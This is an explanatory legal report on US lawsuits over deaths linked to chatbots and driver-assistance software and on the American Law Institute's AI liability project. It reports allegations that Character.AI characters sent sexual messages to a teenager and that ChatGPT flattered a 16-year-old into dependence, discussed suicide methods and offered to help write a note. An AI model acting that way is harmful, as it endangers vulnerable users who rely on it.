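# US lawsuits over injuries from AI and the American Law Institute's liability project

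## The American Law Institute project and the tort law behind the cases

When an AI system plays a part in a death or an injury in the United States, tort law usually determines who pays. A tort is a civil wrong, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Most tort law is common law, which judges developed case by case, and each state has its own version. The rules that courts now apply to chatbots and driver-assistance software come from disputes over cars, drugs and machines.

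The American Law Institute (ALI) is a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors whose texts American judges often follow. It has been working on principles for lawsuits over injuries from AI since October 2024, while courts are still deciding the first of these cases. The main ones are a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death, a group of suits against OpenAI over suicides and killings, and the trials over crashes of Tesla cars running the company's Autopilot software.

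### What an injured person has to prove

Take an ordinary electric heater. It tips over at night on a bedroom carpet, the carpet catches fire, and the owner suffers burns.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care when there was a duty to take it. The owner would have to show what the manufacturer did wrong, for example that its engineers never tested what happens when the heater falls over, though any sensible manufacturer would have. There is seldom any doubt that a manufacturer owes its customers a duty, which is a legal obligation to take care towards them. It is harder to establish that a company owes a duty to a stranger, and without one the claim fails however careless the company was.

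Under strict products liability, a commercial seller is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every precaution. The plaintiff still has to prove a defect, and the harm has to come from a product, because a company that provides a service is generally liable only for negligence. Lawyers in AI cases therefore spend much of their effort on whether software is a product.

A manufacturing defect is a flaw in how a particular unit was made, such as a wire that a worker left loose in one heater. A design defect is a flaw in the plan for the whole product line, such as the lack of a switch to cut the power if the heater falls. Courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury asks whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the danger against the cost and drawbacks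 of a safer alternative, such as adding a cheap switch. States differ on which test they use, and some use both.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that a product, even if well designed, was unsafe because its maker gave no adequate warning of a known or knowable danger, such as a heater's risk of igniting a thick carpet. The maker will often reply that the danger was obvious, or that the owner never read labels and would have ignored a warning.

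That last reply is about causation, the required link between the defendant's conduct or product and the harm. The link must exist in fact. If a candle on the same carpet started the fire, the missing switch made no difference. The link must also be close enough for a court to count it. A court would probably count the owner's fall on the stairs while running from the flames, but probably not a burglary of the empty house a week later. Defendants fight hardest over this second requirement when a deliberate human act comes between the product and the injury, as it usually does in the chatbot cases.

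Suppose, finally, that the owner had draped a towel over the heater. Under comparative fault, the jury divides responsibility by percentage among those who contributed to the harm. If it puts the loss at $1 million and assigns 30 percent to the owner and the rest to the maker, the maker owes $700,000. Many states bar any recovery once the plaintiff's share passes about half. Punitive damages punish the defendant and are added to compensatory damages, which cover the loss. They require much worse conduct than carelessness, such as, perhaps, hiding test results that showed the heater starting fires.

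How much a ruling establishes depends on the stage of the case. A suit opens with a complaint, and the defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss (in California, a demurrer), an early request to end the case. In deciding the motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so if the heater maker loses, nobody has yet found that the switch was missing. In discovery, the parties then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. Either side may ask for summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Most cases settle before trial. If a case reaches a verdict, the trial judge can still reduce or overturn it, and the loser can appeal.

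An early decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let product claims over a chatbot app go forward. Other judges may find the decision persuasive, but it binds no other court because it came from a trial judge, and only an appellate court's decisions bind the courts below it.

### The American Law Institute and section 402A

The ALI was founded in 1923. Its mission, as stated in a release carried by Business Wire, is to clarify, modernise and improve the law. Its Restatements summarise existing case law as numbered rules with commentary, while its Principles recommend rules where there is little case law.

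Both follow the same procedure, set out in the American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle*. One or more reporters, usually law professors, write a Preliminary Draft. Two groups review it: advisers, whom the director picks for their knowledge or perspective, and a Members Consultative Group, which any ALI member may join. When the director thinks the material is ready, the reporters revise it into a Council Draft. The Council, the ALI's governing board, can return it for more work or send it as a Tentative Draft to the Annual Meeting, where the members debate it and vote. The cycle repeats until the Council and the members approve every part.

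Once the members approve a Tentative Draft, it states the institute's position and lawyers may cite it in court, even if the finished volume is years away. According to the American Law Institute, the notes reporters attach to their drafts have a lower status because neither the Council nor the members vote on them.

ALI rules do not bind courts, but state courts regularly adopt them as law. The summer issue of the American Law Institute's quarterly newsletter, the *ALI Reporter* (2026), described two adoptions. The Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted a Restatement test for when a lawyer owes a duty of care to someone who is not a client, and the Supreme Court of Idaho adopted another on restrictions that stop landowners from selling. Hawaii's highest court had already adopted the approach to punitive damages in a new Restatement on remedies before the official volume was published.

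Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the ALI published in 1965, is the leading example in tort law. Before it, a person hurt by a product generally had to prove negligence or sue for breach of warranty, and warranty claims often failed if the victim had no contract with the maker. Section 402A made commercial sellers liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if they had taken all possible care and the victim had bought nothing from them. Little case law supported so broad a rule at the time, and the Supreme Court of California had adopted strict products liability only in 1963. Many other state courts followed, often by adopting section 402A itself, and it became the basis of strict products liability in most of the country. The Florida Supreme Court adopted it in 1976, in *West v. Caterpillar Tractor Company*. Florida's version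 matters here because the Character Technologies suit and the largest Tesla verdict both come from federal courts in that state.

Critics dislike this kind of influence. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit civil liability, argues in its *American Law Institute* that the institute has turned from scholarship to advocacy and now proposes "novel liability expansion". In *From Legal Scholarship to Legal Advocacy*, the association quotes the late Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote that modern Restatement authors had "abandoned the mission of describing the law". Critics also object to reporters' power over the text. In the *Letter to ALI on Copyright Restatement Project* (2026), published by IPWatchdog, members of Congress complained that the reporters on that project were free to ignore their advisers' comments.

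Scalia's objection has less force against Principles, which openly recommend rules. It would regain some of that force if a court treated Principles as a summary of settled law.

### The AI project: scope, drafts and people

The ALI's Council approved *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2024. The lead reporter is Mark Geistfeld of New York University, a scholar of products liability and insurance who has written about autonomous vehicle crashes. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School had joined him as associate reporter by the 2025 annual meeting (American Law Institute, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence Program, 2025 Annual Meeting*, 2025).

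The American Law Institute (ALI) chose to write Principles because there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw that could be usefully restated", Geistfeld said in the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts were already hearing claims about chatbots and other generative AI, but he said those first claims largely concerned copyright and privacy, which the project leaves out. It covers physical harm, meaning bodily injury (including death) and property damage. The ALI has other projects for copyright, defamation and privacy. A claim for emotional distress without physical injury appears to fall outside the project's scope, though the institute said it would consider later whether to extend it.

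In a May 2026 interview on a law firm's podcast, Geistfeld said the project aimed to work out what existing law would require once "properly adapted to this new technology", according to Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026). The interview also covered whether AI is a product or a service, how to divide liability among a model's developers, deployers and users, and the difficulty of proving causation when even developers cannot fully explain an output. On causation, he pointed to older cases about medicines, toxic chemicals and medical malpractice. In many of those, nobody could observe what had made a particular patient ill, so courts had to rely on evidence about probabilities.

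The project has moved slowly compared with the technology. The American Law Institute convened its advisers and consultative group in March 2025 and presented Preliminary Draft No. 2 to them on 26 June 2026. According to the *ALI Reporter*, the draft contained a revised table of contents for the project's first phase, five sections of an almost entirely new first chapter, and three sections of a chapter on the product/service distinction. The new first chapter bases the project on AI models and systems rather than computer algorithms, the earlier starting point. The draft did not cover the substantive rules of products liability, such as the definitions of defect, on which the outcome of a design-defect trial depends.

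Members of the American Law Institute (ALI) did not vote on any AI text in May 2026. The institute scheduled another meeting for 30 October 2026, again on a Preliminary Draft, the earliest stage in the procedure. As of December 2026, judges therefore have no approved ALI position on AI liability to cite, and the members' next regular chance to vote on one is the Annual Meeting in May 2027. Only ALI members and project participants can get the drafts, by signing in to the institute's website.

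The names of the participants are public, on the page for the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Several advisers work for AI developers:

| Adviser | Employer |
|---|---|
| Che Chang | OpenAI |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Anthropic |
| Rebecca Jacobs | Anthropic |
| Thomas S. Lue | Google DeepMind |
| Andy Song | Google |
| Rob Keele | xAI |

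They sit alongside law professors, practising lawyers and several judges, including Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court, who has presided over California's coordinated state-court litigation on whether social media companies designed their apps in ways that harm young users. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who has presided over the parallel federal cases, is on a second, much longer list, which appears to be the Members Consultative Group. Kevin Newsom, an adviser, sits on the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where Tesla's appeal against a $243 million verdict is pending. Membership is not evidence of what anyone has argued in the meetings or of any effect on the text. Under its rules, the American Law Institute expects members to leave client interests "at the door".

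### Three arguments about who should pay

The project's drafts are not public, so the best public guide to the thinking around it is the scholarship gathered on the *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page of the institute's blog, The ALI Adviser. The page summarises three articles without bylines. Geistfeld has long written on products liability and insurance, and Ramakrishnan has written on the liability of AI developers, with two co-authors, in Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. The two probably divided the articles along those lines, but the summaries do not confirm this, and the blog also publishes posts by outsiders, which it warns do not necessarily represent the institute's position.

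*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* is about the companies that develop and release foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. It offers a "qualified defense" of negligence as the main basis of their liability, arguing that negligence is the broadest and most flexible claim in the common law. That flexibility helps when the same model drafts letters, writes code and talks to lonely teenagers, because a jury can ask what reasonable care required in each setting. But the plaintiff has to find out what the developer did and show that a careful developer would have done better.

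A plaintiff with a strict liability claim avoids that burden if the product is defective. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* concerns products that malfunction, such as a heater that bursts into flames in normal use and destroys itself, so that nobody can say which part failed. Most lawyers assume that the ALI wrote section 402A for manufacturing defects. Based on that assumption, the later Restatement (Third) of Torts defined a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's own design and treated malfunctions the same way. The article criticizes this approach for effectively discarding section 402A's consumer-expectations test as a relic.

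The change may matter little for heaters, because a heater that explodes has almost certainly departed from its design. But a driving system that steers into a barrier, or a chatbot that coaches a user towards self-harm, may be running exactly the code its maker shipped, in which case the plaintiff has no departure to find. A jury applying the older test could simply ask whether the product had performed as safely as an ordinary user would expect. That test is weaker where ordinary users have no settled expectations, which may be the case with a new kind of AI product.

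Some scholars would go further and drop the requirement to prove a defect. They argue that because AI decisions are opaque, victims will usually be unable to prove either negligence or a defect. Commercial distributors of AI should therefore bear strict enterprise liability, under which they would pay for the injuries their business causes without the victim having to prove fault or a defect. The companies would then have a reason to make their systems reasonably safe, and their liability insurance would compensate the injured. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* objects that wider liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating people through insurers, and that ignoring this increase biases the comparison towards strict enterprise liability. In the heater case, the maker would insure against every burn, including those from well-made heaters under draped towels,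 and would try to recover the premium by raising the price. The size of this effect for AI is an empirical question, and insurers have little claims history with which to answer it.

The three positions are fairly consistent. Under them, a victim would recover by proving carelessness or by showing that a product was less safe than people ordinarily expect, but not merely because an AI system caused the injury. Others doubt that adapting existing doctrine will be enough. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. The article appeared on 30 October 2026, the date the ALI had set for its advisers' meeting in Philadelphia.

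## Garcia v. Character Technologies, free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, such as fictional queens and therapists. Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. According to her complaint, he started using the app in April 2023 and within a couple of months could not stay away from it. He grew withdrawn and felt he had fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the characters' messages to him were sexual. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In his last conversation, the *Game of Thrones* character urged him to come home to her.

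Garcia also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the two had earlier built a chatbot model called LaMDA. All the defendants moved to dismiss. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in Orlando, rejected most of their arguments on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage she had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so she was deciding which claims could succeed if Garcia proved those allegations. The case settled before a jury heard the evidence.

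### Is a chatbot app a product?

Florida's strict products liability comes from section 402A, which applies only to a "product" but does not define the word. The examples in its commentary, which include a car, a water heater and a chair, are all physical objects. The later Restatement (Third) of Torts defines the word in section 19(a) to cover tangible goods sold for use or consumption, and things like electricity if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. Conway put that definition in a footnote and did not rest her decision on it. She looked instead at what other courts had done, as the Florida Supreme Court does when asked to extend strict liability to something new.

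Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. Plaintiffs lost suits over Dungeons & Dragons, and over video games and films that had allegedly inspired killings, because the alleged harm came from the content. Courts have disagreed about social media. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook closer to a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year the federal judge overseeing the social media addiction cases considered the platforms' functions separately and found that some of the alleged defects resembled defects in physical goods.

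The Florida decision closest to Garcia's case was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who argued that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court relied on the Restatement (Third) to hold that the app was a product, because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed. Conway followed the same reasoning. She also cited a magistrate judge's recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, though the parties ended that case before the court adopted the recommendation. Neither decision was binding on her.

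Her holding has a limit. Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Four of the allegations show how this works:

| Allegation | Design or content? | Where the line blurs |
|---|---|---|
| The app did not check users' ages | Design | Hardly at all, since a check changes who gets in and leaves the characters' words alone |
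| Characters had human mannerisms, such as saying "Uhm" | Design | The mannerisms are partly words that the model generates |
| Characters sent sexual messages | Content | Garcia also alleged that users could not exclude indecent content, which is a design complaint |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | Garcia also alleged that the app had no reporting mechanism, which is a design complaint |

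Conway added that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This makes the limit much looser, because a lawyer can blame almost any bad message on a missing filter. Garcia would still have had to prove causation for each defect. For example, an age check alone would not have kept out a 14-year-old, because the app was then rated for ages 12 and over. She would have needed to show that the company should have treated teenagers differently once it knew their ages.

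Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the line between design and content makes no sense, because design choices are themselves expression and nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does. This objection works well against the claim about mannerisms but poorly against the claim about age checks. Goldman also argued that an app could never be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment barred the government from requiring one online. A month after Conway's order, however, the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. Some age-check requirements are therefore constitutional, though a general chatbot app differs from a pornography site.

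### Duty, and why Google stayed in the case

Under Florida law, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital does of a confined patient. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. She argued that the company's control over its app was enough, but cited no authority for this.

Conway found a duty on another ground, the Florida Supreme Court's holding in *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992) that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" has a duty to reduce the risk or take precautions against it. The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had alleged in detail that the defendants knew the dangers of humanlike chatbots, so Conway concluded that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could have controlled it. She cited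 no ALI text on this point. Her reasoning takes only a few lines and could apply to almost any consumer chatbot whose developer has studied its risks.

The failure-to-warn claim also survived. The defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged that she usually read warnings or used parental controls. Conway knew of no rule requiring that allegation. Garcia had said that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway found that sufficient at that stage. Goldman asks whether a parent who never used the app would have seen a warning in it, a question a jury would have had to consider.

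Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway accepted both of Garcia's theories for holding it liable anyway. The first was that Google had manufactured a component part. Conway took the rule from a Florida appeals decision that relies on section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in building the part into the product and this made the product defective. Conway wrote that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was defective because it was humanlike, that the founders first built it at Google, and that Google had supplied the specialised computing power without which there would have been no product.

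Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance to it. She alleged that Google's researchers had warned that people would read too much into a chatbot's words, and that Google had refused to release LaMDA on safety grounds. Google replied that nobody can knowingly assist a strict-liability wrong, because strict liability does not depend on knowledge. Conway disagreed, citing the commentary to section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, because a helper can know of a defect even if the seller is liable without knowing of it. She also distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists' use of a service open to everyone. Google, by contrast, had allegedly tailored its cloud services to one customer's needs.

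Google rejected these claims, and its spokesperson said that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not designed the app "or any component part of it" (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments*). Goldman fears that the component theory could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build on it. The order does not go quite that far, since it relies on Google's close involvement with Character Technologies. But section 5 also covers a supplier whose component is itself defective, regardless of the supplier's involvement in the finished product. A model supplier could therefore be liable if a model counts as a component and a humanlike manner counts as a defect. The ALI's drafters will have to address this when they divide liability between model developers and the companies that deploy their models.

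Conway permanently dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for conduct to be outrageous enough, and all of Sewell's conversations took place on a screen. The conduct was also directed at him, and his mother was not present. To support the requirement that she be present, Conway quoted a Florida decision that relies on section 46 of the Restatement (Second).

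### Are a chatbot's words speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Courthouse News reported that Character Technologies pointed to earlier suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on Dungeons & Dragons. The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech and put little emphasis on any right of its own to speak.

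A company cannot normally defend other people's rights in court. Conway allowed it here by analogy with *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law that stopped young men from buying its beer. Character Technologies was in a similar position, because the suit would restrict what it could distribute to its users.

The company still had to show that the output was speech, and here Conway was not satisfied. It had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people talking on social media, both of which courts have protected. She replied that the resemblance had to be explained. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and interaction with a virtual world, and the company had not said why "words strung together by an LLM" do the same. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system that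 generates a chatbot's text.)

Conway found more help in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out the company's choice. Barrett wondered whether this is still true when the owners tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", since it is then unclear whether any person has decided which views to exclude. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second situation, so she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output is speech. She left the question open, and the defendants could have raised it again at summary judgment.

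Garcia had gone further, arguing that speech requires an intention to convey a message and that language models are "machines without sentience or cognition" (her brief is quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*). Conway did not fully accept this. She agreed with the defendants that the intent requirement comes from a test for conduct, such as burning a flag, but she still thought that speech must be expressive. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, also made a more cautious argument in support of Garcia: the First Amendment question depends on facts about how the system works, which a court cannot establish on a motion to dismiss.

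The order drew heavy criticism from free-speech lawyers. Goldman said that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and pointed out that Barrett's musings are not law. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, objected to a footnote in which Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, although nobody had claimed it was. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that the rights belong to developers, who make expressive choices when they train and adjust a model, and to users, who steer it towards what they want to read. The brief added that if the output had no protection, the government could control what AI systems may tell people.

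Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at the Hoover Institution, makes a similar case. In the Hoover podcast *AI And Free Speech*, he compares AI to a camera, a tool that people use to create speech. He also recalls a Cold War case about communist propaganda sent from abroad, in which the Supreme Court protected the Americans who wanted to read it without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. His fellow host Jane Bambauer, in a post republished by Libertarian Guide as *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, credits him with showing the flaws in Conway's analysis. For example, she thinks Florida obviously could not ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor.

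The critics are probably right about the general question. The propaganda case is hard to reconcile with Garcia's argument about intention, because it makes the reader's right independent of the sender's. But Garcia could still have won even if chatbot output is speech. Courts award damages for some kinds of speech, such as defamation, and a claim that an app failed to check ages has little to do with what its characters said. Her claims over the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide, which are closest to the alleged harm, would have become much harder to win.

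According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately, and FIRE urged her to grant it. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which also agreed to settle with families who had brought similar suits in other states. Lyons (2026) writes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case ended "without a definitive answer" on speech. The Eleventh Circuit has not reviewed any part of the order, so other judges can still reject it.

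### Section 230 and content from "another" provider

Conway's order does not mention Section 230, the 1996 statute that usually protects internet companies from suits over what their users post. The company's motion to dismiss did not address it either, according to All Global News' *Character AI First Amendment Claim*.

Section 230 has a three-part test, which a Massachusetts court recently applied to Instagram (Mondaq, *In Massachusetts Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*). The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that information must come from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company that helps to create something can lose protection for it. *A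 Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a court using this definition against LiveRamp, which sells dossiers on people, because it had helped create them.

A chatbot company can easily pass the first part of the test but has trouble with the last, because its own model generates the replies. The company might argue that the model only rearranges text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* recounts Volokh's response that people also rearrange words they have come across and are still liable for libel. The company has a stronger position when the user did much to shape the output, for instance by tricking the model into producing something its safeguards were meant to block. Reason reported Goldman's suggestion that the law might then treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. Character.AI users can also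 create their own characters by giving a name, a description and a definition, but Garcia alleged that even these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

The best evidence of how courts will approach the question comes from two advertising cases. On 24 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, ruled on suits against Meta by people who said that fraudulent investment ads on its platforms had harmed them. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 because, even if the scammers had inspired the wording, it was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads, and he dismissed the case under Section 230. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative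 AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 doesn't protect anything new that a model generates. That reading would exclude most of what a chatbot writes from protection.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June. They had got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta itself made false statements, but Seeborg held that this turned their case into a securities suit, which a federal statute bars them from bringing under state law. Chatbot plaintiffs face a similar trade-off. The more they argue that the company created the words, the easier it is for the company to say that they are suing over its speech, or over the "ideas or expressions" that Conway left outside products liability. It is also awkward for defendants to claim the words as protected expression while attributing them to someone else under Section 230.

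Like Meta, OpenAI has invoked Section 230, which was among its defences in a suit over a teenager's suicide. A suit alleging that xAI's Grok chatbot turned photographs of three teenagers into sexual images could also test the statute, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies. Jonathan Blavin, a lawyer for Character Technologies, has written that courts are growing more reluctant to apply it at the motion-to-dismiss stage when an AI tool allegedly contributed to unlawful content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230's protection, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

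A company that loses an argument under Section 230 must normally wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. Meta and TikTok face thousands of suits in federal court alleging that they designed their apps to be addictive. The trial judge ruled that Section 230 barred some claims about platform features but let others continue. Meta appealed straight away, arguing that the section gives it a right not to be sued. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, dismissed the appeal. The court held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit (No. 24-7032, published on FindLaw as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*).

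Meta had relied on a clause stating that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges read this as a rule that federal law overrides state law. They wrote that Congress must be explicit when it creates a right to avoid trial, and that it had not been explicit here. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, replied that the main value of Section 230 is ending weak cases before they become expensive. *Section 230 stories*, by Masnick and Beadon, cites the Ninth Circuit's warning in the 2008 *Roommates.com* case about "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that the full court said in the same case that the section must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". The new opinion cites *Roommates.com*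 several times but doesn't address that passage, which is a weakness. Still, a trial judge can dismiss a case under Section 230 as early as before and can permit an immediate appeal, though companies have lost the right to appeal immediately without permission. An AI company that lost an early Section 230 argument in a federal court in California would usually have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before any appeals court considered whether the section covers chatbots.

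In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health through the design of their platforms. Meta also asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Character.AI would have difficulty making that argument because its own model generated the messages to Sewell.

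## Lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides and killings

*Garcia* settled before trial, and the main chatbot death cases still in court are against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The leading case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed later in 2025, that he came to treat the chatbot as his closest confidant. They allege that it discussed suicide with him at length, gave him practical information about methods and offered to help him write a note.

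### The Raine complaint and OpenAI's answer

The parents are suing several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on seven claims. Four are for design defect and failure to warn, each pleaded as both strict products liability and negligence. The fifth relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under it, the Raines allege that OpenAI violated a criminal statute against deliberately encouraging suicide and practised psychology without a licence. The sixth claim, for wrongful death, would compensate the parents for their own loss. The seventh is a survival action, which carries on the claims Adam could have brought had he lived, including those for his suffering and for punitive damages.

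Some of the alleged defects are features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The parents say that OpenAI made users dependent on it through a memory that stored personal details, humanlike expressions of empathy and constant flattery. They also object to the rules OpenAI wrote for its models' behaviour, which changed twice before Adam died:

| Date | Rule on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
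| 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm leaves the list of disallowed content. The model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" but should still "never change or quit the conversation" |

Edelson PC describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording it quotes covers only certain kinds of content. The firm also gives two dates for the end of the rule, May 2024 in its narrative and February 2025 in the design-defect claim. OpenAI's lawyers will probably exploit both points.

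The main safer alternative the parents propose is for ChatGPT to refuse and then automatically end the conversation. They argue that OpenAI knew how to build such a stop because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. They also propose age verification, parental controls, consistent safety rules and fuller testing before release.

In November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers answered the lawsuit, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Carrier Management, 2025). They wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. They added that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he first used ChatGPT, and that he had told it that people he reached out to had ignored him. The company also accused him of misuse because its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business &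 Human Rights Resource Centre.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted the chats selectively. The company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only selected parts of them sealed.

### Duty and defect

The Raines rely on the rule that manufacturers owe their customers a duty of reasonable care in design. Against them, OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The Supreme Court of California held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. It distinguished the pastors from hospitals and doctors with a patient in their care.

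*Nally* favours OpenAI if ChatGPT resembles an untrained counsellor who failed to get help for someone. But the Raines also allege that ChatGPT made Adam's condition worse and helped him plan his suicide. The ordinary duty of care covers harm that a defendant's own conduct helps to create, so a judge who accepts their account has little reason to apply *Nally*.

To win on strict liability, the parents must also show that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Courts have typically treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes, and the *Garcia* ruling does not bind a California judge. If OpenAI wins this argument, the parents lose their two strict liability claims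 but can still pursue negligence.

California lets a plaintiff prove a design defect under either the consumer-expectations test or the risk-utility test. Under the first, the Raines say that no ordinary person expects a homework tool to coach a teenager through a suicide. OpenAI could reply that ordinary users have no settled idea of how a chatbot should handle such a conversation, and California courts reserve this test for products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. The risk-utility test may suit the parents better because, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

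eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, before the suit, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* that the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut off users who mention suicide, because they find it jarring. ChatGPT was supposed to keep talking while pointing them to helplines. The copyright comparison shows that OpenAI could build an automatic stop, but refusing to provide the text of a novel puts no one in danger, and abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person might. The complaint also cites a less drastic option from a group of clinicians, who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by immediately saying that it is not human and directing the user to a crisis line. The parents could more easily defend that alternative at trial.

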